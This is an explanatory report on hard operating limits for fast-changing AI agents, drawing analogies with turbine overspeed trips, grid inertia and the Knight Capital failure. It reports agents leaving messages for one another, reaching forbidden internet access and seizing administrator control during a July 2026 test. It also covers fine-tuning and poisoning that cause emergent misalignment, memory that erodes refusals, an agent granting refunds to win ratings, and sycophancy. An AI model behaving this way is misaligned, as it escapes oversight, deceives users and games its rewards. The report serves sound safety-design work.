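# Hard operating limits for learned systems that can change their behaviour quickly

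## What an operating limit is, and which systems change their own behaviour

An operating limit is a bound on what a machine or process may do while it runs. Engineers set such limits for reactors, power grids, aircraft and trading systems, and they back the important ones with equipment that acts without waiting for a person. People who run learned software, above all AI agents built on language models, now face the same problem in a less familiar form. An agent can start to behave differently within hours, because someone has retrained it or rewritten its instructions, or because it has piled up notes that it later acts on. Whoever runs one, or has to judge how someone else runs one, needs to know whether it calls for a limit that nobody can override during operation, how to specify that limit, and what protection disappears when the system has no physical inertia. (Inertia here means stored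 energy, or another physical property, that makes a system's state change gradually after a disturbance.)

### A turbine and its trip

The main turbine of the AP1000, a nuclear power plant that Westinghouse designed, supplies most of the vocabulary. Steam spins the turbine at 1,800 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the electrical load on its generator holds it back. If a fault on the grid removes that load, the steam goes on pushing with nothing to push against. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, explains in a guide to overspeed trips that the steam flow must then stop very quickly, because a turbine that runs too fast can disintegrate and throw out pieces as missiles. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* sets out what happens as the speed rises:

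| Share of rated speed | rpm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,800 | Normal running |
| 101% | 1,818 | The control system begins to close the steam valves; no trip |
| 110% | 1,980 | First trip: all steam valves shut |
| 111% | 1,998 | Backup trip, with its own sensors, hardware and software |
| 120% | 2,160 | Test speed for every finished rotor before it enters service |

The operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions within which a system may run. For this turbine it is mostly a range of speeds, but the speed control also prevents the operator from holding the rotor at speeds within that range where its blades or bearings resonate. An envelope can also include conditions that no gauge shows. SSG-70, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide on operating limits for nuclear plants, lists minimum staffing and a minimum of working equipment among those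 limits.

A hard limit is a bound enforced by a mechanism that neither the system nor its ordinary operator can override during operation. For the AP1000 turbine, 120% can reasonably be taken as that bound, since every rotor has passed a test at that speed. A trip is an automatic protective action that starts when a measured quantity reaches a set value, called the trip setting (110% for the turbine's first trip). Designers place the trip setting short of the hard limit to allow for measurement error and response time. Response time runs from the start of a harmful change until its effects stop growing, so it includes noticing the change, deciding what to do and stopping it. For the turbine, a gap of ten percentage points can be enough because the rotor is heavy and gains speed gradually.

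Other turbines follow the same order of steps with slightly different numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews designs against a description of a typical machine. In a draft revision of its *Standard Review Plan* (2007), the control system has cut off steam completely by about 103%, a mechanical device trips at 111% and an electrical backup trips at 112%.

Most failures of the AP1000's turbine protection also trip the turbine. Hydraulic pressure holds the steam valves open against springs. To trip the turbine, solenoid valves drain the fluid, and the springs and the force of the steam push the valves shut. A burst pipe or a loss of power to the controllers would have the same effect. The backup trip requires two of three speed channels to agree, which keeps a single bad sensor from causing a false trip (a protective action taken when there is no danger). If two speed inputs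 fail, however, the turbine trips anyway, because the designers preferred a false trip to a turbine running at an unknown speed.

After a trip, the machine should end up in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. Once its steam is shut off, the turbine coasts down without further control. *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, notes that some safe states last only while the process is being controlled, and that a state which is safe in one respect can increase the danger in another. The reactor that supplies the turbine's steam, for example, still needs cooling after shutdown because its fuel keeps giving off heat.

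A fallback is a simpler or earlier system that takes over when operators or a trip stop the learned one. The turbine has no learned part and no true fallback. Its closest equivalent is the bypass described in the NRC's review plan, which lets steam flow around the stopped turbine so that the reactor can shut down in an orderly way. For a language-model agent, the fallback might be last month's version, an old rule-based script or a clerk with a telephone.

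### Alarms, overridable limits, hard limits and instructions

People use the word "limit" for several arrangements that behave very differently under stress. The IAEA guide puts the main ones in order using the example of a reactor whose coolant heats up. The measured coolant temperature is a proxy for the temperature of the fuel cladding, the metal that encloses the fuel. The coolant first reaches an alarm setting, which warns the staff. If they respond slowly or the disturbance is large, it reaches the limit for normal operation, where a person can still bring the temperature back down. The next level is the "safety system setting", another name for a trip setting, at which automatic equipment starts to act and takes effect after a delay. The highest level is the safety limit, beyond which significant amounts of radioactive material might escape from the fuel.

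An alarm, then, only informs. The process carries on unless somebody does something.

An overridable limit holds the process back, but the person in charge can let it proceed. The AP1000 turbine has one too. In automatic mode, its control system compares readings such as rotor stress with alarm limits. If a reading exceeds its limit, the system ignores further changes in load until the alarm clears or the operator overrides it. This kind of limit suits conditions that an experienced operator may assess better than the controller does, but it gives no protection against an operator who is hurried or wrong.

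US law is stricter about reactor safety limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, the trip setting must trigger automatic action that corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds the safety limit. If the reactor exceeds the limit anyway, the operating company must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's authorization.

Software allows a fourth arrangement that the turbine lacks, the instruction. Suppose a company has an AI agent order its supplies. A message to the manager when the day's spending passes $3,000 is an alarm. A pause at $4,000 that lasts until the manager clicks "approve" is an overridable limit, but it isn't a limit if the software lets the agent click "approve" itself. If the bank declines any spending above $5,000 a day, and neither the agent nor the manager on shift can raise that ceiling, the company has a hard limit. If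 the company only writes "never spend more than $5,000 a day" at the top of the agent's prompt, it has an instruction.

That sentence is text the language model receives along with the rest of its input, and it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. This usually works. But if the model does produce an order for $6,000, perhaps because a later message contradicts the rule or a supplier's web page contains text written to mislead it, the sentence can't stop the payment. The bank's ceiling, set at the same amount as the written rule, would still block it.

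Whether a limit is hard also depends on the condition of the equipment at the time. Ornstein's *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (1995), written for the NRC, reconstructs how a turbine at the Salem Unit 2 nuclear plant destroyed itself on 9 November 1991. An operator was running a monthly test at full power. To avoid an unwanted trip, he had to hold down a lever that disabled the mechanical overspeed trip and twelve other trip signals, which left three solenoid valves as protection. A 1.5-second drop in oil pressure then shut the steam valves and set off a reactor shutdown. When the pressure recovered, the steam valves reopened and the turbine, by now disconnected from the grid, sped up. The solenoid valves did not stop it because all three had stuck. The rotor reached about 2,900 rpm against a rated 1,800, blades went through a steel casing more than an inch thick, and leaking hydrogen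 exploded. The plant lost six months of operation, at a cost of between $100 million and $600 million, but no radioactivity escaped.

Two of the three valves had failed a test three weeks earlier. The staff did not believe both could fail at once and blamed the test procedure. The turbine's manufacturer had put the chance of such a turbine throwing out missiles at between one in ten million and one in a million per year of operation. Ornstein used the operating record to estimate the chance of destructive overspeed at about one in a thousand. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single accident, but the manufacturer's figure assumed maintenance and testing that the plant had not done.

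Salem's design had a hard limit with backups, but during the test a lever bypassed the limit and the three backup valves were stuck. The AP1000's hydraulics keep the protection in force during tests on a running turbine, so this kind of bypass is avoidable. Anyone who calls a software limit "hard" should expect to be asked who can switch it off for maintenance and what protects the system in the meantime.

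### Learned components and agents

The turbine's speed controller follows written rules. It subtracts the actual speed from the desired speed and moves the valves according to the difference, so an engineer who reads the program can work out what the valves will do at 1,818 rpm. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training instead of written rules. In a language model, the written program is fairly short and consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition. What the model does with a sentence depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted little by little until the model produced the outputs its developers wanted on a huge body of examples. Two models with the same code can therefore behave quite differently if their parameters differ.

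Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its code. Reading the parameters helps little, because no single parameter holds a rule such as "refuse large orders". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside these networks, but not all of it. In practice, people learn what a model does by running it, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

This undercuts a rule that works well for reactors. The IAEA guide recommends that staff bring the plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its state or if it behaves in an unpredicted way. A language model constantly produces outputs that nobody predicted, and much of its usefulness comes from them, so applying the rule literally would stop it every few minutes. A workable envelope for a learned component has to be based more on things that can be checked from outside, such as payments made or files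 deleted, than on whether the behaviour was expected.

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in software that runs a loop. The software sends the model a goal, instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. If the model's output is a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model for the next step. Many agents also have a memory, typically files that they write in one session and read in a later one. An agent's permissions are the accounts, passwords, network connections and spending rights that determine which requests succeed. The output "Delete the customer database" has no effect unless software with the right password acts on it. The loop and the permissions are ordinary written software, so an engineer can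 read them and put a limit there even though the model is opaque.

### Three kinds of change

The agent's next action is a function, *a* = *f*(*θ*, *s*, *x*), where *θ* is the model's parameters, *s* is the standing set-up around the model (instructions, memory, tools, permissions, the number of copies running), and *x* is whatever comes in from the world at that moment. Most agents choose partly at random, so strictly the function gives the probabilities of different actions. A change in any of the three terms can change the agent's behaviour.

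The parameters change when someone trains the model further or replaces it. The purchasing company might retrain its agent each night on the day's orders, or the model's supplier might release a new version under the same name. A company that holds the parameter file can detect a change by comparing the file with yesterday's copy, but one that rents the model over a network has to rely on the supplier to report it.

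The set-up can change even when the parameters are fixed. A manager might edit the instructions, or an engineer might connect a tool for signing contracts. The agent can also change its own set-up. If it writes "orders from this supplier need no check" into its memory, it will read that line tomorrow and may act on it. This is the most common way for a system to alter its own behaviour, and it involves no training. Comparing parameter files will not reveal these changes, so the operator also needs a record of every change to the instructions, memory, tools and permissions.

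Finally, a system can behave differently without being changed, because it meets new conditions. For example, an agent that has behaved well for a year might start hoarding paper when a shortage triples the price. The old tests were accurate, but they no longer apply. Only monitoring the system's inputs or actions will reveal the problem, because its files are the same as before. For nuclear plants, the IAEA guide recommends that every modification prompt a check of whether the operating limits need to change, and that the operator also review the limits periodically even if nobody has modified the plant.

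Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. When the agent reads a misleading web page, it meets a new condition. If it then saves the page's claim to memory, its set-up has also changed, and the effect continues after it leaves the page.

### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is what a system does in given circumstances. Capability is what it could do if someone gave it the task and helped it do its best. Either can change without the other. Editing the purchasing agent's instructions may make it use a different supplier tomorrow without making it more capable. A new model may be capable of breaking into the supplier's computers and yet place the same orders as the old one, so the spending log looks the same. New tools and more copies can make the whole system more capable without changing the model's parameters.

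A trip needs something to measure while the system runs, so it suits behaviour such as spending per hour or the number of files deleted. An unused capability can't be measured this way. People have to look for it with tests designed to bring it out, and a poor result may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. AI developers deal with this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or judged ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A threshold resembles a trip setting, but the response takes longer because people run the tests at intervals, interpret the results and then decide what to do.

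## How quickly learned systems change, and by what routes

A test result holds only while the system stays roughly as it was when tested. In the cases below, test results stopped holding after a few dozen training steps, over a weekend, overnight, and in one experiment after a single customer gave an agent a good rating. The model's parameters changed in the first two cases, but in the rest only something around the model changed.

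### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that had security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers were about harming people or taking over the world. This effect, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

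How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate. Other training data can produce higher rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports answered 168 questions outside their training subject, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers were misaligned.

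Any fine-tuning can weaken the effects of a model's earlier training, so these experiments need a control. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight more fields, from health to car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers did not produce broad misalignment, which indicates that the content of the examples was the cause. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses the same kind of control, with 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code and matched sets of 7,049 medical answers.

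A model can become misaligned even when only part of its training set is bad. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. A quarter was enough to cause misalignment with the health data, while code took three quarters. They warn that someone could deliberately poison a training set with examples that look merely incorrect.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found that not every model is susceptible. They trained 12 models with publicly available parameters on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12, which is less surprising given that many of the test questions, like the advice, were about safety and harm.

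Misalignment can appear suddenly during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model over about 40 training steps and compared each copy with a model that had learned from secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. By then the model had learned 93% of the coding task, so a developer who stopped there would have kept most of the benefit. In the other affected runs, the last copy without misalignment came between step 8 and step 36. Models trained on medical advice became misaligned much earlier, when they had learned about 39% of the task.

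Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They trained one 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also in the opposite order. Misaligned answers jumped soon after training on bad advice began, but they could not reliably reproduce the phase transition described in earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction in which the parameters move. It appeared once, around step 200, and was absent from the later phases of training.

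Rao and colleagues also cast doubt on how easily good data repairs the damage. Wang and colleagues had cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each. Rao and colleagues at first saw a similar recovery within 40 examples, which even seemed to protect the model against later bad data. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they evened out the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This is a reason not to rely on quick repair, though it doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which used a different model and different data.

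The evidence is therefore stronger for the jump in bad answers than for any sudden event inside the model, and the jump's timing varies too much to predict. A training run of this size usually takes hours at most. If the purchasing company from the last section retrains its agent every night, the agent could go through the whole change between one morning's check and the next.

### An update from the supplier

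On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o that ran ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the sequence of events. Staff watched early use and read user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted roughly five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback.

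OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes looked good individually but were bad in combination. During this kind of training, the developer scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

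Before release, the model did well in automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The A/B test was little use for detecting sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

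Outsiders had little chance of learning about the change from a document. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so the company did not announce it in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

### A change of instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X when a user types "@grok". At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code that prepares Grok's input. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", sometimes unprompted.

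Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that new code had unexpectedly added old, discarded instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and experimented with the instructions until they found the lines responsible. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI concluded that together these lines made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

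According to a fuller copy of the statement, on a web page called *groks instructies*, xAI switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the change, and other services using xAI's language models were not affected. If so, those services are a rough control, because their models did not have the added lines and kept working normally.

All of this is xAI's own account, and there was another possible cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Anyone following the published text could have seen that edit, whereas the lines that xAI blamed came in through other code.

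The company says it tests each new model alone, then again after connecting it to Grok, with Grok's instructions and tools. These tests did not prevent a failure that occurred without a new model.

Such a change can also happen without the company's approval. In May 2025 Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, which xAI attributed to an "unauthorized modification". According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, the company promised checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. The July failure came less than two months later.

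### Memory, tools and workflows that the agent writes

People made the change in both of those products. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that alter parts of their own set-up during ordinary work.

A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model, worked through three rounds of software repair tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. Researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's parameters were identical in both conditions. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material raised refusals to only 66.9%.

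In a second test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made up 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a patient with a gunshot wound because similar responses had earned good feedback before. Across seven leading models, an average of about 72% of responses served the old measure of success at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memories, none did, which shows that memory alone can cause this behaviour. Hand-written histories can be more tempting than real ones, so the 72% doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

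In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent went through 100 rounds with simulated users, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. The logs record that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten questions are too few to estimate the size of the drop well, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

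In the same study, safety declined gradually when training changed the models' parameters. Shao and colleagues let two models train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems that the models had made up, checking safety every ten steps. A daily check would have a fair chance of catching a decline like that, but it could miss the refund habit, which could start and spread within an afternoon.

Tools that agents write for later use introduce ordinary security flaws. In 25 paired tasks, an agent first did something harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it had written. The second task was similar but risky, such as unpacking an archive that contained a path to a sensitive system file. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, and the worst did so in 76%. Sometimes the tool itself was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without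 the necessary checks. Agents did even worse with other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn them into tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that to 69%.

The order of the steps also matters. An optimising program spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's workflow to improve its test scores. The result was a seemingly harmless workflow that generated three answers and combined them, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured more detailed answers, which are often more dangerous when the request is for malicious software.

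### More capability from the same model

One test shows how much the set-up can add to a system's capability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model on the same day.

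The difference came mainly from the harness, the software loop around a model. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. This lets the model build on its earlier work.

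The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, so it is better to compare scores at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning set to "none", it reached 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. The runs at maximum cost about $26,000 in the Standard harness and $17,000 in OpenAI's.

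Astra's parameters did not change during the day, so these numbers do not show that the model improved. The lower score reflects how much the plainer harness held it back. Other kinds of work may not show a similar jump, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and, as ARC Prize itself says, lack the complexity of the real world. Comparisons between models are also misleading if the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also made, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had earned its score in the Standard harness.

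Still, anyone who had judged Astra by the Standard harness alone would have badly underestimated what it could do with two features switched on. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in Sol. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

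Software can also find such improvements without a person choosing them. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, review systems that revise an agent's instructions, memory and code while its parameters stay fixed. In one set of results, this kind of revision raised the small model GPT-5.4-nano's score on a test of spreadsheet work from 29.9% to 77.6%. The larger GPT-5.5 started at 37.4% and reached 76.2% with an older method of improving its instructions. Wei and colleagues caution that the comparison did not hold costs equal. Still, the result shows that a system restricted because its model is small and weak can become much more capable without a larger model.

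### The routes compared

The evidence is strongest for supplier updates and changed instructions. Both happened to products in wide public use, and the dates are known to within a day or even an hour. The causes are less certain because the evidence for them is what OpenAI and xAI said about their own mistakes. The effect of the harness is also well measured. Those measurements come from an organisation that didn't build the model, but they mainly cover one set of games.

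Several laboratories have reproduced emergent misalignment, though the researchers deliberately chose bad training data and many models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on the insecure code. The evidence on self-written memory, tools and workflows is weaker still, and most of the numbers given here come from one team's small simulated tests. This route can change a system's behaviour between one task and the next without anyone deciding to change it, so limited evidence is not a sign of low risk.

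Wei and colleagues note that records of the set-up are easier to use than parameter files because people can read them and compare versions directly.

| Route | Time taken | Who can cause it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | A few dozen steps, usually hours at most | Whoever runs the training or can slip examples into its data | New parameter file, training data, any saved copies |
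| Supplier's update | About two days to release; about five until the old GPT-4o was back | The supplier | Full records at the supplier; customers may get only a release note |
| New instructions | Immediate; Grok ran with them for 16 hours | Anyone who can edit the instructions or the code that assembles them | Version history, and a complete one only if it covers that code too |
| Self-written memory, tools and workflows | From one task to the next | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose requests, ratings or code it takes in | Readable files, if the operator keeps the old versions |
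| Different harness or settings | Immediate | The operator or the supplier | Settings and code history; retained reasoning may be unreadable |

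## How much time there is to respond, with and without inertia

How much damage a sudden change does depends on how soon someone or something stops it. The time to harm runs from the start of a harmful change until it causes damage that the operator is not prepared to accept. Protection works only if the response time is shorter:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Sensors, staff and equipment determine how long a response takes. In physical machines, inertia provides much of the time available for it. A heavy rotor can't double its speed in a millisecond, whatever its controller does, and engineers design its protection around that limit. Software has no such guarantee, so its operators have to create the time deliberately or manage with very little.

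### Spinning generators on a power grid

The generators in conventional power stations all spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in the United States and 50 Hz in Europe. When a large power station fails, customers keep drawing the same amount of power. The spinning rotors of the remaining generators supply the missing power from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. According to *Inertia in the NEM explained* (2023), a guide from Australia's grid operator, AEMO, the rotors respond instantly and through physics alone. If the frequency falls too far, circuit breakers automatically cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, which engineers call load shedding.

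The frequency starts to fall at this rate, in hertz per second:

initial fall = *f*₀ × *P* / (2 × *E*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost power and *E* is the kinetic energy stored in the remaining rotors. The 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so a rotor that loses 1% of its energy slows by only about 0.5%.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds (MW·s) of stored energy loses 1,000 MW. The frequency initially falls at 50 × 1,000 / 400,000 = 0.125 Hz per second. If the threshold for load shedding is 48.8 Hz, shedding starts after 9.6 seconds, assuming nothing responds before then and the frequency keeps falling at its initial rate. With half the stored energy, it starts after 4.8 seconds.

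Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through a case with less time to respond. Thirty generators of 1,000 MW each supply a 60 Hz grid, and one fails. The other 29 store about 115,000 MW·s. The formula gives a frequency drop of 0.26 Hz per second, which matches their figure. Most of the United States starts load shedding at 59.5 Hz, so this grid has only about two seconds before load shedding starts.

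Customers' equipment slows the fall in frequency a little. Many industrial motors draw less power as the frequency drops, and by the time it reaches 59.6 Hz the shortfall in this example has shrunk from 1,000 to about 700 MW. This effect and the motors' inertia together extend the available time from 1.8 to 2.2 seconds. The size of the failure matters much more. The available time is about one second if the grid loses 2,000 MW and more than six seconds if it loses 500 MW.

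Power stations use this time to raise their output. Sensors detect the falling speed and open mechanical valves that admit more steam or water, but the valves take time to move. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries mostly connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current without a rotor spinning in step with the grid. These sources don't naturally add inertia, so as they replace conventional generators, the frequency falls faster after a failure.

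Texas had to deal with this before the rest of the country because it has a small separate grid and a lot of wind power. One of its solutions was to let noncritical electricity users disconnect automatically when the frequency falls. NLR's *Understanding Inertia Without the Spin*, a video transcript, reports that they disconnect in less than half a second. Denholm and colleagues report that, with such measures, Texas kept its grid reliable while wind supplied up to 58% of its power at one moment in 2019.

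The available time also depends on the frequency at which load shedding starts. Texas starts it at 59.3 Hz instead of 59.5 Hz, which raises the available time from 2.2 to 3.5 seconds in the 30-generator example. The lower setting gains this time by letting the frequency fall further before the breakers act, not by making the grid steadier, so it leaves less room if the first round of load shedding is not enough.

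A grid that responds faster therefore needs less inertia. This is encouraging for software, because a system with little inertia can still be safe if its protection is fast enough. But inertia has an advantage over a fast controller, because an operator can't change how much inertia a generator provides while it is connected and spinning at grid frequency. Nobody can disable it by holding down a lever during a test, as happened with the protection at Salem.

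### Delayed neutrons in a reactor

A nuclear reactor's response time also comes from its physics, though not from the inertia of a heavy moving part. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Reactivity measures how far this chain reaction is from a steady state. At a reactivity of 0.001, each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the one before.

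That seems slow, but a generation may last only 0.0001 seconds. If all the neutrons appeared at the moment of splitting, the power would grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) in

0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 seconds.

After one second it would be about 22,000 times higher. Control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the reaction, take on the order of seconds to drop into the core, so they would arrive far too late.

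In uranium-235, however, about 0.65% of the neutrons appear later, when fragments of the split atoms decay. These are the delayed neutrons, and the rest are prompt neutrons. At a reactivity of 0.001, the prompt neutrons alone are still about 0.55% short of what the reaction needs to sustain itself. Growth has to wait for the delayed ones. With *β* for the delayed share, *ρ* for the reactivity and *λ* for the average rate at which the fragments decay (about 0.08 per second), the time for the power to grow by a factor of *e* is roughly

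(*β* − *ρ*) / (*λ* × *ρ*) = (0.0065 − 0.001) / (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 70 seconds.

This calculation treats all the delayed neutrons as one group. A fuller one sorts them into six groups by how late they appear and gives a growth time of a little under a minute. In both calculations, the power first jumps by nearly a fifth within a fraction of a second and then climbs slowly. The delay affects less than 1% of the neutrons but makes the growth time several hundred times longer.

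The extra time disappears if the reactivity gets too high. At 0.0065 the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and somewhat above that the power again multiplies within a fraction of a second. A limit that keeps reactivity well below this value preserves the time in which every other protection works. Some software limits can also preserve time. A cap on the number of agents running at once, for example, keeps a failure from spreading faster than people can respond, though it doesn't make any one agent safer.

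### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software was not a learned system, but a fault in a learned trading agent could do damage just as quickly.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. (Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.) The program at fault was an order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had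 moved the code that counted how many shares a customer's order had already obtained, and nobody had retested the old function afterwards. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function.

When customers' orders arrived with that switch on, the seven updated servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending out smaller orders without registering that the exchanges had already filled them. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

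Knight had warnings an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

The firm's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted trades would have passed in about one second at that morning's average pace. But nothing connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Under this report's definitions, the $2 million figure was not a limit. An automatic check before each order left the firm, which an SEC rule already required, could have acted within that second.

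Knight's technicians spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The company had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Bad responses under time pressure are common in other fields too. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Misbehaving automation can speed up events and leave the crew less time than they expect to diagnose the fault, and a false alert can prompt the wrong action. Eighteen selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that an operator should not assume there will be as much time to decide in an emergency as in a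 drill.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. This time the systems were learned, and the harm took days to develop.

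The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for others during training | |
| 26 May | Some gained forbidden internet access | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
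| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
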